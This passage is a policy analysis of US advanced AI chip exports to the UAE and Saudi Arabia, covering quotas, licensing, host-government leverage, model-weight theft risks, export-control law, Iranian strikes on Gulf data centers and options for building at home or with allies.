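President Trump announced AI deals with both countries in May 2025. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the largest project, a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, which the government effectively controls, pays for the campus and owns the buildings. American companies such as OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to run the AI systems in the campus's first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE.

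According to press reports, a preliminary agreement lets the UAE import up to 500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips a year, 400,000 for American companies operating there and 100,000 for G42. At 3.4 kW per chip, a year's quota would draw 1.7 GW, so the campus could be full in about three years.

In Saudi Arabia, the main buyer is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia announced a first delivery of 18,000 GB300 chips, and Humain hopes to have 6.6 GW of capacity by 2030. Amazon and Humain also plan to invest more than $5 billion in a separate "AI Zone", where Amazon will run the cloud service.

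The Commerce Department granted the first approvals under these deals on November 19, 2025. G42 and Humain may each buy up to 35,000 GB300s if they meet security and reporting requirements, which the Middle East Institute urged the department to publish. A much larger approval reportedly followed in July 2026. *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (Авдеев, 2026), an article on the Russian site ServerNews, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Washington cleared mass purchases by the UAE after the country helped in the war with Iran.

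| Term | Status |
|---|---|
| UAE may import up to 500,000 chips a year | Reported |
| 400,000 go to American companies, 100,000 to G42 | Reported |
| No Chinese technology or staff; usage logs, audits and US inspections | Reported as expected license terms |
| G42 and Humain may buy up to 35,000 GB300s each | Published |
| Security and reporting requirements for those chips | Existence published, contents not |
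| UAE finances equally large data centers in the United States | Published as a pledge |
| UAE may buy chips on a large scale (July 2026) | Reported |

The White House announced the investment pledge in May 2025, saying that the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. If officials enforced this gigawatt for gigawatt, an American power shortage would slow the Gulf projects too, because each would require an equally powerful data center on the American grid.

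Much less has been built than the quotas allow. Khazna, G42's data center company, has finished two buildings with 200 MW of capacity at the Abu Dhabi campus, Nagraj reported on December 8 (*UAE–US AI Campus*, 2026). They are only now entering commissioning, the testing before normal use (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). In October, the plan was still for them to operate in 2026 (EconoTimes, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026). That capacity could power roughly 60,000 to 80,000 GB300s, depending on whether the 200 MW includes cooling. This is at most a sixth of one year's reported quota.

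Public evidence of chip deliveries comes mostly from company announcements. In August, for example, CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) covered an expansion by Aleria, a smaller Emirati company. The expansion includes a data center in the United States, so some of the 16,000 chips may not be in the Gulf.

### An earlier template that the Gulf did not use

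BIS already had a standard procedure for trusted foreign sites, the Data Center Validated End User program, which it launched in 2024. A data center operator applies once, and US officials vet it. Suppliers can then ship it advanced chips without a separate license for each sale, and the operator accepts audits and files reports.

By October 2025, no Gulf company appeared to have joined the program. Chavez suggests that the governments preferred tailor-made deals or that the requirements were too strict. The program would have had one clear advantage over the deals because every applicant faces the same public rules, whereas outsiders can't judge whether G42 is complying with requirements they have never seen. But Chavez doubts that even a validated operator would have to show the US government how it divides up its computing power or what models it trains.

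The most detailed safeguards in the Gulf come from a private contract. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed an agreement that the US and Emirati governments had helped negotiate. Microsoft runs its cloud inside G42's buildings, G42 screens customers to exclude Chinese ones, and a joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the terms, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. The text is secret, and it appears to cover only the systems Microsoft operates. As of October 2025, Stargate UAE had no equivalent agreement.

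### What a host government can demand

A company can't move a data center after building it, so the host government gains bargaining power once the site opens. The government can then raise taxes, ask for customers' records or cheap computing time, delay permits, cut the power or seize the machines.

American governments can do several of these things too. States can end tax breaks and local voters can block projects. In June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. But a company in Texas can challenge an official in an American court, and no other government can take its chips. In Abu Dhabi, a state with its own foreign policy makes the final decision, and Washington has to negotiate with it.

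Cutting off electricity is a particularly cheap threat for the host to carry out. According to the Carnegie researchers' figures, a new 100 MW data center in the United States earns nearly $200 million a month and pays about $5.5 million for power. If prices in the Gulf are similar, a state utility that cut off such a site for a month would lose about $5.5 million in sales, while the operator would lose about 36 times as much. G42 owns the buildings and would presumably lose rent too, but the operator would still have good reason to agree to a modest demand.

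Seizure is less attractive to the host, because it would lose access to future chips. Suppose that the reported quotas run for three years, American companies have 1.2 million chips in the UAE, and the government takes them all. Del Sozzo and colleagues' doubling time of 1.43 years means that chip performance grows by about 62 percent a year. Measured in chips of the latest generation, the haul would be:

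400,000 × (1 + 1/1.62 + 1/1.62²) ≈ 800,000

If the UAE kept to the agreement instead, G42's own quota over the next three years would bring it, in the same units:

100,000 × (1.62 + 1.62² + 1.62³) ≈ 850,000

The threat to stop exports protects American sites only until Washington carries it out. A host government that expects three more years of shipments would do better to leave the American chips alone, but if it expects Washington to cut it off soon, it would do better to seize them.

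Smaller breaches are more likely, and deciding how to punish them is harder. Chavez describes a site that starts with 100,000 licensed chips and adds a few thousand more, then extra cooling, then another building. No single step prompts a new review, but the result is a data center that US officials never evaluated. He also points out that Washington's main remedy, revoking a license, is costly and comes only after the damage is done.

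Investment gives each side some leverage over the other. American courts and sanctions could reach Emirati investments in American data centers, which gives the UAE a reason to behave well. But Gulf investors also help finance American AI companies, and those companies may lobby Washington to overlook a breach.

### Stolen model weights

A thief needs far less hardware to run a stolen model than its developer needed to train it. The hypothetical trillion-weight model from the section on electricity takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so four servers with eight H100s each could hold one copy and run it. Those 32 chips are a thousandth of the 32,000 in the earlier training example, although serving millions of users would require far more.

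Location matters little for theft over the internet, since a hacker in Shanghai can attack a server in Abu Dhabi or Ohio in much the same way. An employee with the right password is also a danger in either place. But moving a site abroad changes who can get into the building. The local partner may hire the guards and technicians, and the host's intelligence service can put pressure on them or enter with a legal order. Microsoft has considered a "vault within a vault" for G42's sites, which would separate the chips and model weights from the rest of the building physically and in software.

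An operator can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours over an ordinary connection of one gigabit a second, but 185 days at one megabit a second. A strict limit is practical at a site that only trains models, because such a site sends large files to just a few known addresses, such as the company's own backup servers.

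Limiting outbound data is much less practical at a site that serves users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site sends out 100 million answers a day of four kilobytes each, or 400 gigabytes in total. A thief who could hide stolen data in a tenth of that traffic could copy two terabytes of weights in 50 days. Inference abroad also requires a copy of the weights at every site, so it probably puts them at greater risk than training abroad does, even though training sounds more sensitive.

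There is much less evidence about stolen weights than about smuggled chips. Chavez lists exposure of weights among the risks of any overseas site and expects safeguards to reduce that risk but not remove it. A stolen model loses value quickly when its developer releases a better one every few months, so a single theft helps China less than a steady supply of chips, though repeated theft would be far more serious.

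### What American law covers when a model is made abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule and no longer in force, added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The law firm King & Spalding explains that a new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights produced abroad on chips made with US technology. An Emirati company that trained such a model in Abu Dhabi would have needed permission to send the weights to China.

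BIS never enforced its control on model weights, and in November 2026 it removed the list entry for them, 4E091, as Morrison Foerster notes. An American license can still govern the chips in Abu Dhabi, but no specific control applies to models trained on them.

The loss is smaller than it seems because the control did not apply to private models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to Jared Kaplan's disclosure, cited earlier, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were below that level, so a control with that threshold would not have covered them.

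The Commerce Department has since shown that it can restrict a model without a list entry. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says the company shut off both models for every customer, and calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular leading model.

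Commerce later allowed a list of organizations and their foreign employees to access Mythos 5 (Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). It then lifted the restrictions altogether (The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*), and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a license requirement on one company immediately and without public comment. Just Security notes that Commerce has often used such letters to stop chip exports to China. Commerce cited two powers for the Anthropic order, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows BIS to require a license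 for specific exports by notifying the exporter.

Lawfare considered the legal basis plausible on its face, because American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog is more skeptical. The letter restricted the models themselves, but users receive only a model's answers, and BIS has said that potential access alone does not count as a release. The 2014 opinion on cloud software raises the same problem, because if a foreigner who runs a program on an American server does not receive the software, it is hard to see how asking Claude a question would transfer the model.

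Anthropic complied, so no court had to settle this. An American lab that trained its next model in Abu Dhabi would probably comply too, since it has just as much to lose at home. An Emirati company with its own model might not, because it isn't American and, without the 2025 control, its weights may fall outside US export law unless they contain enough controlled American technology. Washington could then enforce the conditions on the company's chips, if it had written suitable ones, or refuse the next shipment.

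None of these powers can prevent someone from stealing a model. American trade secret law makes the theft a crime, and it can apply abroad if the thief is American or carried out part of the theft in the United States, but prosecutors can't retrieve a stolen model from China.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

In March 2026, drone strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE and an AWS facility in Bahrain, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Six months later, AWS announced that it could not restore several of them.

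AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", groups of data centers with separate power supplies, so that a fire or a power failure should disable only one. In the UAE, it permanently lost one of its three zones. In Bahrain, the strikes damaged several zones and effectively took the whole region offline, Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Zones work well against accidents. If each of three zones has an independent 1 percent chance of being down, all three will be down together one time in a million. This calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because an enemy can target all three zones on the same night.

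*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers lost data permanently. In the UAE, customers had stored the lost data only in the destroyed zone. Other customers had to move their work to other regions (*Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, Hindustan Times, 2026).

An AI developer could fairly easily protect its model against the loss of a site. A two-terabyte copy of an unfinished model takes less than half an hour to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second link, so a company that regularly sent copies to another country would lose only a few hours or days of training. But it would still lose the chips. The nearly 300,000 chips in a one-gigawatt site cost about $12 billion at $40,000 each, and replacing them would require an export license and a new building.

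American data centers also face sabotage and cyberattacks, but those in Texas are out of range of drones launched from Iran. The Abu Dhabi plan would put five gigawatts of capacity, enough for nearly 1.5 million GB300s, on a single ten-square-mile site. War damage could also make diversion easier, because a dishonest owner could report working chips as destroyed and sell them.

The strikes have not stopped construction in the Gulf. Nvidia said in October that its plans there had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). That is weak evidence about the danger, since Nvidia sells the chips and usually doesn't own the ones at risk. The completed buildings in Abu Dhabi are better evidence, because G42 has its own money in them. But according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, the UAE is also considering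 underground data centers, which would presumably take longer to build and cost more. In the Carnegie researchers' war scenarios, delay and insurance quickly used up the UAE's small lead.

### The case for building in the Gulf

Supporters of the agreements argue that American companies will remain in charge, Chinese suppliers will stay out, and the hosts will behave because they need American chips. The Middle East Institute adds that American companies could serve Asia and Africa from sites that the US government has approved.

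All of these sites use American technology, but they are under American control only where an American company runs the machines, as Microsoft does inside G42's buildings. If the reported split holds, American companies will run four-fifths of the UAE's chips. But the approvals of November 2025 went to G42 and Humain themselves, and Humain is expected to fully own and operate its Nvidia sites. G42 also wants to sell AI services abroad, so American officials will need to know who its customers are.

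G42's record on Chinese suppliers is good so far. It removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. Chavez notes that it did so voluntarily and not under the Microsoft agreement, so it could reverse these steps without breaking that contract. It has little reason to for now. Measured by 16-bit speed, 500,000 GB300s equal about 1.25 million H100s, while Huawei's entire output for 2026 equals about 880,000. China could not match the reported UAE quota even if it sent every chip Huawei made. This weakens Chavez's argument that a refusal would hand the Gulf market to China, at least until Huawei can make many more chips, and it means Washington could have asked for stricter terms.

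The hosts' dependence is the strongest part of the case, and the seizure calculation supports it. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, describes the Gulf's plans as a huge bet on Nvidia, and a government in that position can't risk losing its supplier. But this dependence only gives Washington leverage if it is willing to use it. Washington reportedly approved large chip sales to the UAE in return for help in a war. An administration that needs Emirati air bases or investment in the next crisis may decide that a few thousand unreported chips, or a Chinese customer under another name, are not worth a quarrel.

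## Limits on building abroad, more power at home, and siting with allies

License conditions and location checks apply to chips that are already going abroad. The US government could also change how many chips go abroad and where they go by limiting how much companies build in other countries, helping them get power sooner at home, or encouraging them to build in allied countries. Premise 5, that no remedy restores control at a bearable cost, must be true of these policies too.

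Without any such policy, companies will mostly build where they can get power. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, expects data centers to drift toward places with cheap electricity, few obstacles and generous incentives. He warns that the United States can't always rely on the governments of those places or protect the data centers there from Beijing.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS wrote limits on building abroad into the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a White House fact sheet published with the rule, called it essential not to "offshore this critical technology".

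The rule sorted countries into three tiers, which the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes in detail. The United States and 18 allies, including Canada, Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, were in the top tier and could buy chips almost freely. Most countries were in the middle tier. Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo were in the bottom tier and could buy almost none.

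Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The cap measured total computing power, so it allowed fewer chips of newer, more powerful types. At 40,000 TPP each, it would have allowed just under 20,000 GB200s, which need about 56 MW. The chips allowed under India's three-year cap would therefore have filled little more than half of the 100 MW site that the Carnegie researchers modeled. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and security.

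The main exceptions to the cap were orders of up to roughly 1,700 GPUs and chips for local companies that passed a long security review. An approved company could buy the equivalent of 320,000 GPUs over two years. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS chose these allowances to keep such companies about a year, or one chip generation, behind the largest training clusters. By the earlier calculation, 32,000 H100s can finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so 320,000 could do it in nine. Although BIS was trying to keep the very largest training runs in the US, an approved Emirati or Indian company could still have trained a very good model.

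American companies that passed the review could build in middle-tier countries too, but the rule limited where they put their AI computing power. For a company with 10 GW, assuming it uses the same chips everywhere, the limits work out as follows:

| Location | Share of the company's AI compute | With 10 GW |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50 percent | 5 GW or more |
| All countries outside the top tier together | At most 25 percent | 2.5 GW or less |
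| Any one middle-tier country | At most 7 percent | 0.7 GW or less |

A company that built nothing in the middle tier could put 5 GW in Canada or Japan. A company would have to build in at least four middle-tier countries to use its full 2.5 GW allowance there.

The 7 percent limit would have been the hardest to meet for a company planning a very large foreign site. To own a gigawatt of chips in Abu Dhabi, a company would have needed about 14 GW worldwide. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. All AI chips sold through 2025 would draw 30 GW. If Google's chips account for a quarter of that, it could have put only about 0.5 GW in the UAE.

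In a power shortage, these limits would have done little at first. Suppose a company has 8 GW in the United States and 2 GW in Canada, and can't get any more American power. It can still add 6 GW in allied countries before its American share falls to half, or about 3.3 GW in the middle tier before the middle tier's share reaches a quarter. Once half of its compute is abroad, each new gigawatt abroad requires another at home. The rule would therefore have stopped companies from expanding abroad only after years of shortage, when they had the fewest alternatives.

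### Why BIS never enforced the rule

Many middle-tier countries considered themselves close American allies, including Israel, Singapore, and members of NATO and the European Union. Belgium was in the top tier, but Poland was not. Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry and partner governments. Gibson Dunn notes that US export regulations had never before included a requirement about where companies keep their computing power.

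In *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Egan (2025) argues more broadly that relying too much on restrictions alienates allies and encourages them to look for other suppliers. The US is unlikely to lose many customers to Huawei soon, because Huawei's output is low. But restrictions can still damage relations with allied governments, and Washington needs their help to catch smugglers.

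Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it, but the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another year and a half. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether Commerce could stop enforcing the rule with a press release. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) treated the decision not to enforce as itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress.

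BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its caps and location shares, on November 19, 2026. It kept an exception that lets private companies abroad receive advanced chips to develop and manufacture such chips, but not to train AI models.

Under the Gulf agreements, G42's reported quota of 100,000 Blackwell chips a year isn't very different from the Diffusion Rule's limits, which would have allowed an approved Emirati company about 126,000 GB200s over two years. The quota for American companies is a much bigger change, because the rule would have let them build a lot abroad but not this much in one small country. Their 400,000 chips a year would draw about 1.4 GW. To stay within the rule's 7 percent limit for a single country, the companies would have needed 19 GW worldwide for the first year's chips and 58 GW for three years' worth.

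### Trading chips for investment

In March 2026 the Trump administration considered a worldwide licensing system of its own. Alper and Nellis described a draft for Reuters, in which the conditions became stricter as the number of chips rose:

| Size of installation | Condition in the draft |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | Possibly a license, unless the exporter monitors the chips and the buyer's software prevents clustering |
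| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits from US export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Possibly investment in American AI data centers, or security guarantees |

At 3.4 kilowatts per chip, 200,000 GB300s need almost 0.7 GW, so the investment condition applied to very large projects. Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the draft did not exempt close allies. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the think tank IFP, told Reuters that the draft could help prevent diversion, but objected that a worldwide requirement looked more like leverage in negotiations with allies than a security measure.

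Commerce withdrew the draft on March 13, just over a week after the Reuters report (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). An official called the discussions preliminary. The department had already said it preferred to build on its agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which both promised to invest in the United States. BIS added licenses for five more countries in November, but Morrison Foerster lists no investment condition among the changes.

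Foreign investment would do little about a power shortage unless it paid for new power supply. American developers already have the money for data centers and are waiting for turbines, substations and permits. A Gulf fund that finances another data center in Ohio would face the same wait. Washington would get more from the bargain if it asked for new power plants or transmission lines, though even these would take years to build.

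### Putting American buyers first

Congress has considered a different limit, which would give American customers the first chance to buy advanced chips. Under the GAIN AI Act, a company seeking a license to sell them to an arms-embargoed country or another "country of concern" would have to certify that Americans had a right of first refusal (Congressional Record, 2025). The Senate included the measure in its defense bill in October 2025, but the House did not.

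David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to drop the GAIN AI Act. According to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration thought the act would interfere with global sales of American chips and with recent deals on sales to China. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argues that it would revive key features of the Diffusion Rule and cover even older chips. By December, negotiators were expected to leave the act out of the defense bill, as Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported, and the final law did not contain it.

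A narrower version has been in force since January 2026, when BIS began considering H200 sales to China case by case. The Federal Register text requires the seller to certify that these sales won't delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips, and that making chips for China won't take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.

Such rules have less effect when power is scarce. A company whose servers are sitting in a warehouse for lack of power has no reason to buy more, so it passes up the chips, and the exporter can truthfully certify that no American buyer was kept waiting. The GAIN AI Act also wouldn't limit American building abroad. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* counts about two dozen countries of concern, and a Microsoft site in Johor would be in none of them. The 50 percent limit on H200 sales to China loses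 less of its effect, since it depends on what Americans receive. If American companies buy fewer H200s because they can't power them, the Chinese allowance shrinks too.

### More power at home

Each extra gigawatt of American electricity could keep a gigawatt of chips within reach of American courts and inspectors. Adding power at home requires no agreement with a foreign government, but it faces opposition from people who live near the data centers and share the grid with them.

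On January 14, 2025, the day after BIS issued the Diffusion Rule, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal land for huge AI data centers. President Trump replaced that order on July 23, 2025, with one that speeds up federal permits for AI data centers needing more than 100 MW and for their power equipment. The Energy Department then chose four of its sites for data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

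A county has much less power to stop a project on federal land. But most data centers stand on private land, where state and local officials make the main decisions. Faster federal permits can speed up building on a wetland or laying a pipeline, but they don't help a developer whose neighbors have voted against the project, as many did in November.

Grid connections are a bigger obstacle. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, to consider common rules for connecting to high-voltage lines any customer that needs more than 20 MW. Under his proposal, a data center could have its connection studied faster if it agreed to cut its power use when the grid was under stress. This is the most promising federal idea, because the grid has spare capacity for most of the year. State regulators objected that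 connecting customers is their job, and a dispute over who is in charge could cause delays.

In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, to write clearer rules for data centers that get electricity from a power plant next door. Sharing a site with a plant can save years of waiting for new power lines, but it adds to the electricity supply only if the plant is new. If the plant already existed, its other customers lose the electricity that the data center uses.

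The quickest federal measure was to stop old plants from closing. In May 2025, the Energy Department used emergency powers to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open, days before its owner planned to retire it, and later extended the order. The plant can generate about 1.4 GW, but keeping it open adds no new capacity, and electricity customers have to pay for it.

It is too early to judge the other measures by how many data centers are running. Carnegie estimates that American projects take 24 months on average, so one approved on the day of Trump's order would open in July 2027. The early signs are discouraging, though, since Amazon still lacked power for some of its servers in autumn 2026.

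To ease some of the local opposition, Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments that can really shorten the wait to offer faster approval in return for clean energy, investment in the grid or tax commitments, rather than spend public money on such a profitable industry. They estimate that avoiding a six-month delay is worth $353 million to a 100 MW site, so a developer could pay half of that for grid upgrades and still be far better off. The Cornell estimate cited earlier implies that data centers on four grids left about $5.1 billion of their 2025 infrastructure costs to others, an amount that thirty such sites could cover if each paid that half.

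The Carnegie researchers also recommend solar panels and wind farms as temporary power for sites waiting for a grid connection. Trump's order names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment but not wind or solar. That is a strange omission for a policy meant to save time, since developers are also waiting for gas turbines.

### Building with allies

Egan recommends keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, while supplying less powerful systems to other countries. She proposes using AUKUS, the security partnership with Australia and Britain, to get around American bottlenecks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a wider coalition of democracies whose members approve each other's infrastructure investments faster. They aim to shift construction toward democracies, and say the world doesn't need to build more AI data centers overall.

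Export law already makes it fairly easy to site data centers in allied countries. Most companies need no license to put Nvidia chips in Britain, Canada or Finland. The exceptions are mainly companies with their headquarters or parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and data centers that will supply a lot of computing power to such companies. The obstacles are power, equipment and permission to build, as in the United States.

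Pax Silica, a State Department initiative that began in December 2025, mostly concerns supply chains. Its members have signed a declaration to cooperate on critical minerals, chipmaking, energy and AI infrastructure. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore were early members, and the UAE, Qatar and India joined in early 2026. More secure supplies of minerals and chips could help everyone build, but the declaration doesn't give any member a faster grid connection. Membership also doesn't guarantee easier access to chips. Singapore signed at the start, and eleven months later BIS put it on the list of five countries that need licenses because of the risk of diversion.

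### Are allied grids any faster?

Most allied grids are slower than the American one. A British project takes 34 months by the Carnegie estimates, and South Korean and German projects take even longer. If American waits grew by a year, to 36 months, Britain would be just two months faster, and South Korea and Germany would still be slower. Waits also vary within Britain, where a grid connection takes roughly three years in Scotland but five or more in some other areas.

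For a company that can't get a gigawatt in Texas, however, how soon it can get another site matters more than how long the average American project takes. A Scottish site in three years is better than an American one in five. France's prepared sites near power stations are attractive for the same reason.

Britain and Australia are among the closest American allies, but Britain is slow to build and Australia had no publicly known major AI cluster by mid-2026. When the Carnegie researchers add a year to American projects, the United States, already slower than the UAE, also falls behind Finland, Canada and India. Finland and Canada were also in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule, so they are better candidates than the AUKUS partners for escaping a power shortage soon.

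Allied countries are also smaller. By the Epoch AI comparison cited earlier, 4 GW of AI data centers would take about 3 percent of Japan's electricity generation, 7 percent of France's and 12 percent of Britain's. Building that much in all three would add a useful 12 GW, but British voters might well object to giving that share of their electricity to American AI companies. Allies can offer spare grid capacity, but developers there would compete with American projects for the same turbines and transformers, so the wait for equipment won't get shorter unless manufacturers make more.

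Egan notes that even close partners have called for computing capacity that doesn't depend on the United States. She suggests technical privacy protections to reassure them, but Washington could still cut off future chips, a power it wants to keep. American policy has also been hard to predict. Egan listed Brazil among six priority partners in July 2025, but BIS added a license requirement for the country in November 2026.

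### If power stays short for five years

Suppose that American companies have 20 GW of AI capacity, all in the United States, and want 80 GW in five years, but that American power can supply only 60 GW. The numbers are invented, though the starting point is close to the American share of the chips sold through 2025. Without a change in policy, 20 GW will go abroad, to whichever countries can connect it first. The table shows what each remedy might do:

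| Policy | In the United States | Abroad | Never built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule shares | 60 GW | 20 GW | 0 |
| A stricter rule, with 90 percent at home | 60 GW | 6.7 GW | 13.3 GW |
| Federal measures that add 10 GW of power | 70 GW | 10 GW | 0 |
| Faster approval in allied countries | 60 GW | 20 GW, with 12 GW in allied countries | 0 |

The Diffusion Rule's limits would not have kept any of this capacity at home. The 20 GW abroad is exactly a quarter of the total, the most the rule would have let companies put outside allied countries. If they did, the limit of 7 percent per country would have made them spread it over at least four countries. No single host could then have threatened more than 5.6 GW, but BIS would have had to deal with more governments and inspect more sites.

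A stricter limit would raise the American share by shrinking the total. American companies would lose a sixth of the capacity they wanted, and the chips could go to foreign companies instead, unless BIS restricted those sales too. Such a limit would strengthen control more than it would American leadership. It makes sense only if officials think that most compute abroad will end up helping China, and the evidence on large American-owned sites doesn't support that view.

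More power at home gives Washington the firmest control over each gigawatt, and it's the best remedy to the extent that it's available. But a shortage that lasts five years means that the federal measures haven't met demand. They could still reduce how much training goes abroad, though with more pollution, less say for local voters, and higher bills for other customers if developers don't pay their share.

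When the United States can't power new capacity at home, building it in allied countries keeps the most compute within reach of US law. Export controls formally apply to American-designed chips in any country, but Canadian or Finnish courts are more likely than Emirati ones to assist an American investigation. Neither Canada nor Finland has to be offered chips in return for cooperating. The United States does give up the right to send in its own inspectors, along with some jobs and tax revenue. Companies also lose time. A British site that opens ten months later than an average American one loses about $450 million for every 100 MW, and a company that can open sooner in the Gulf will have to be persuaded to wait.
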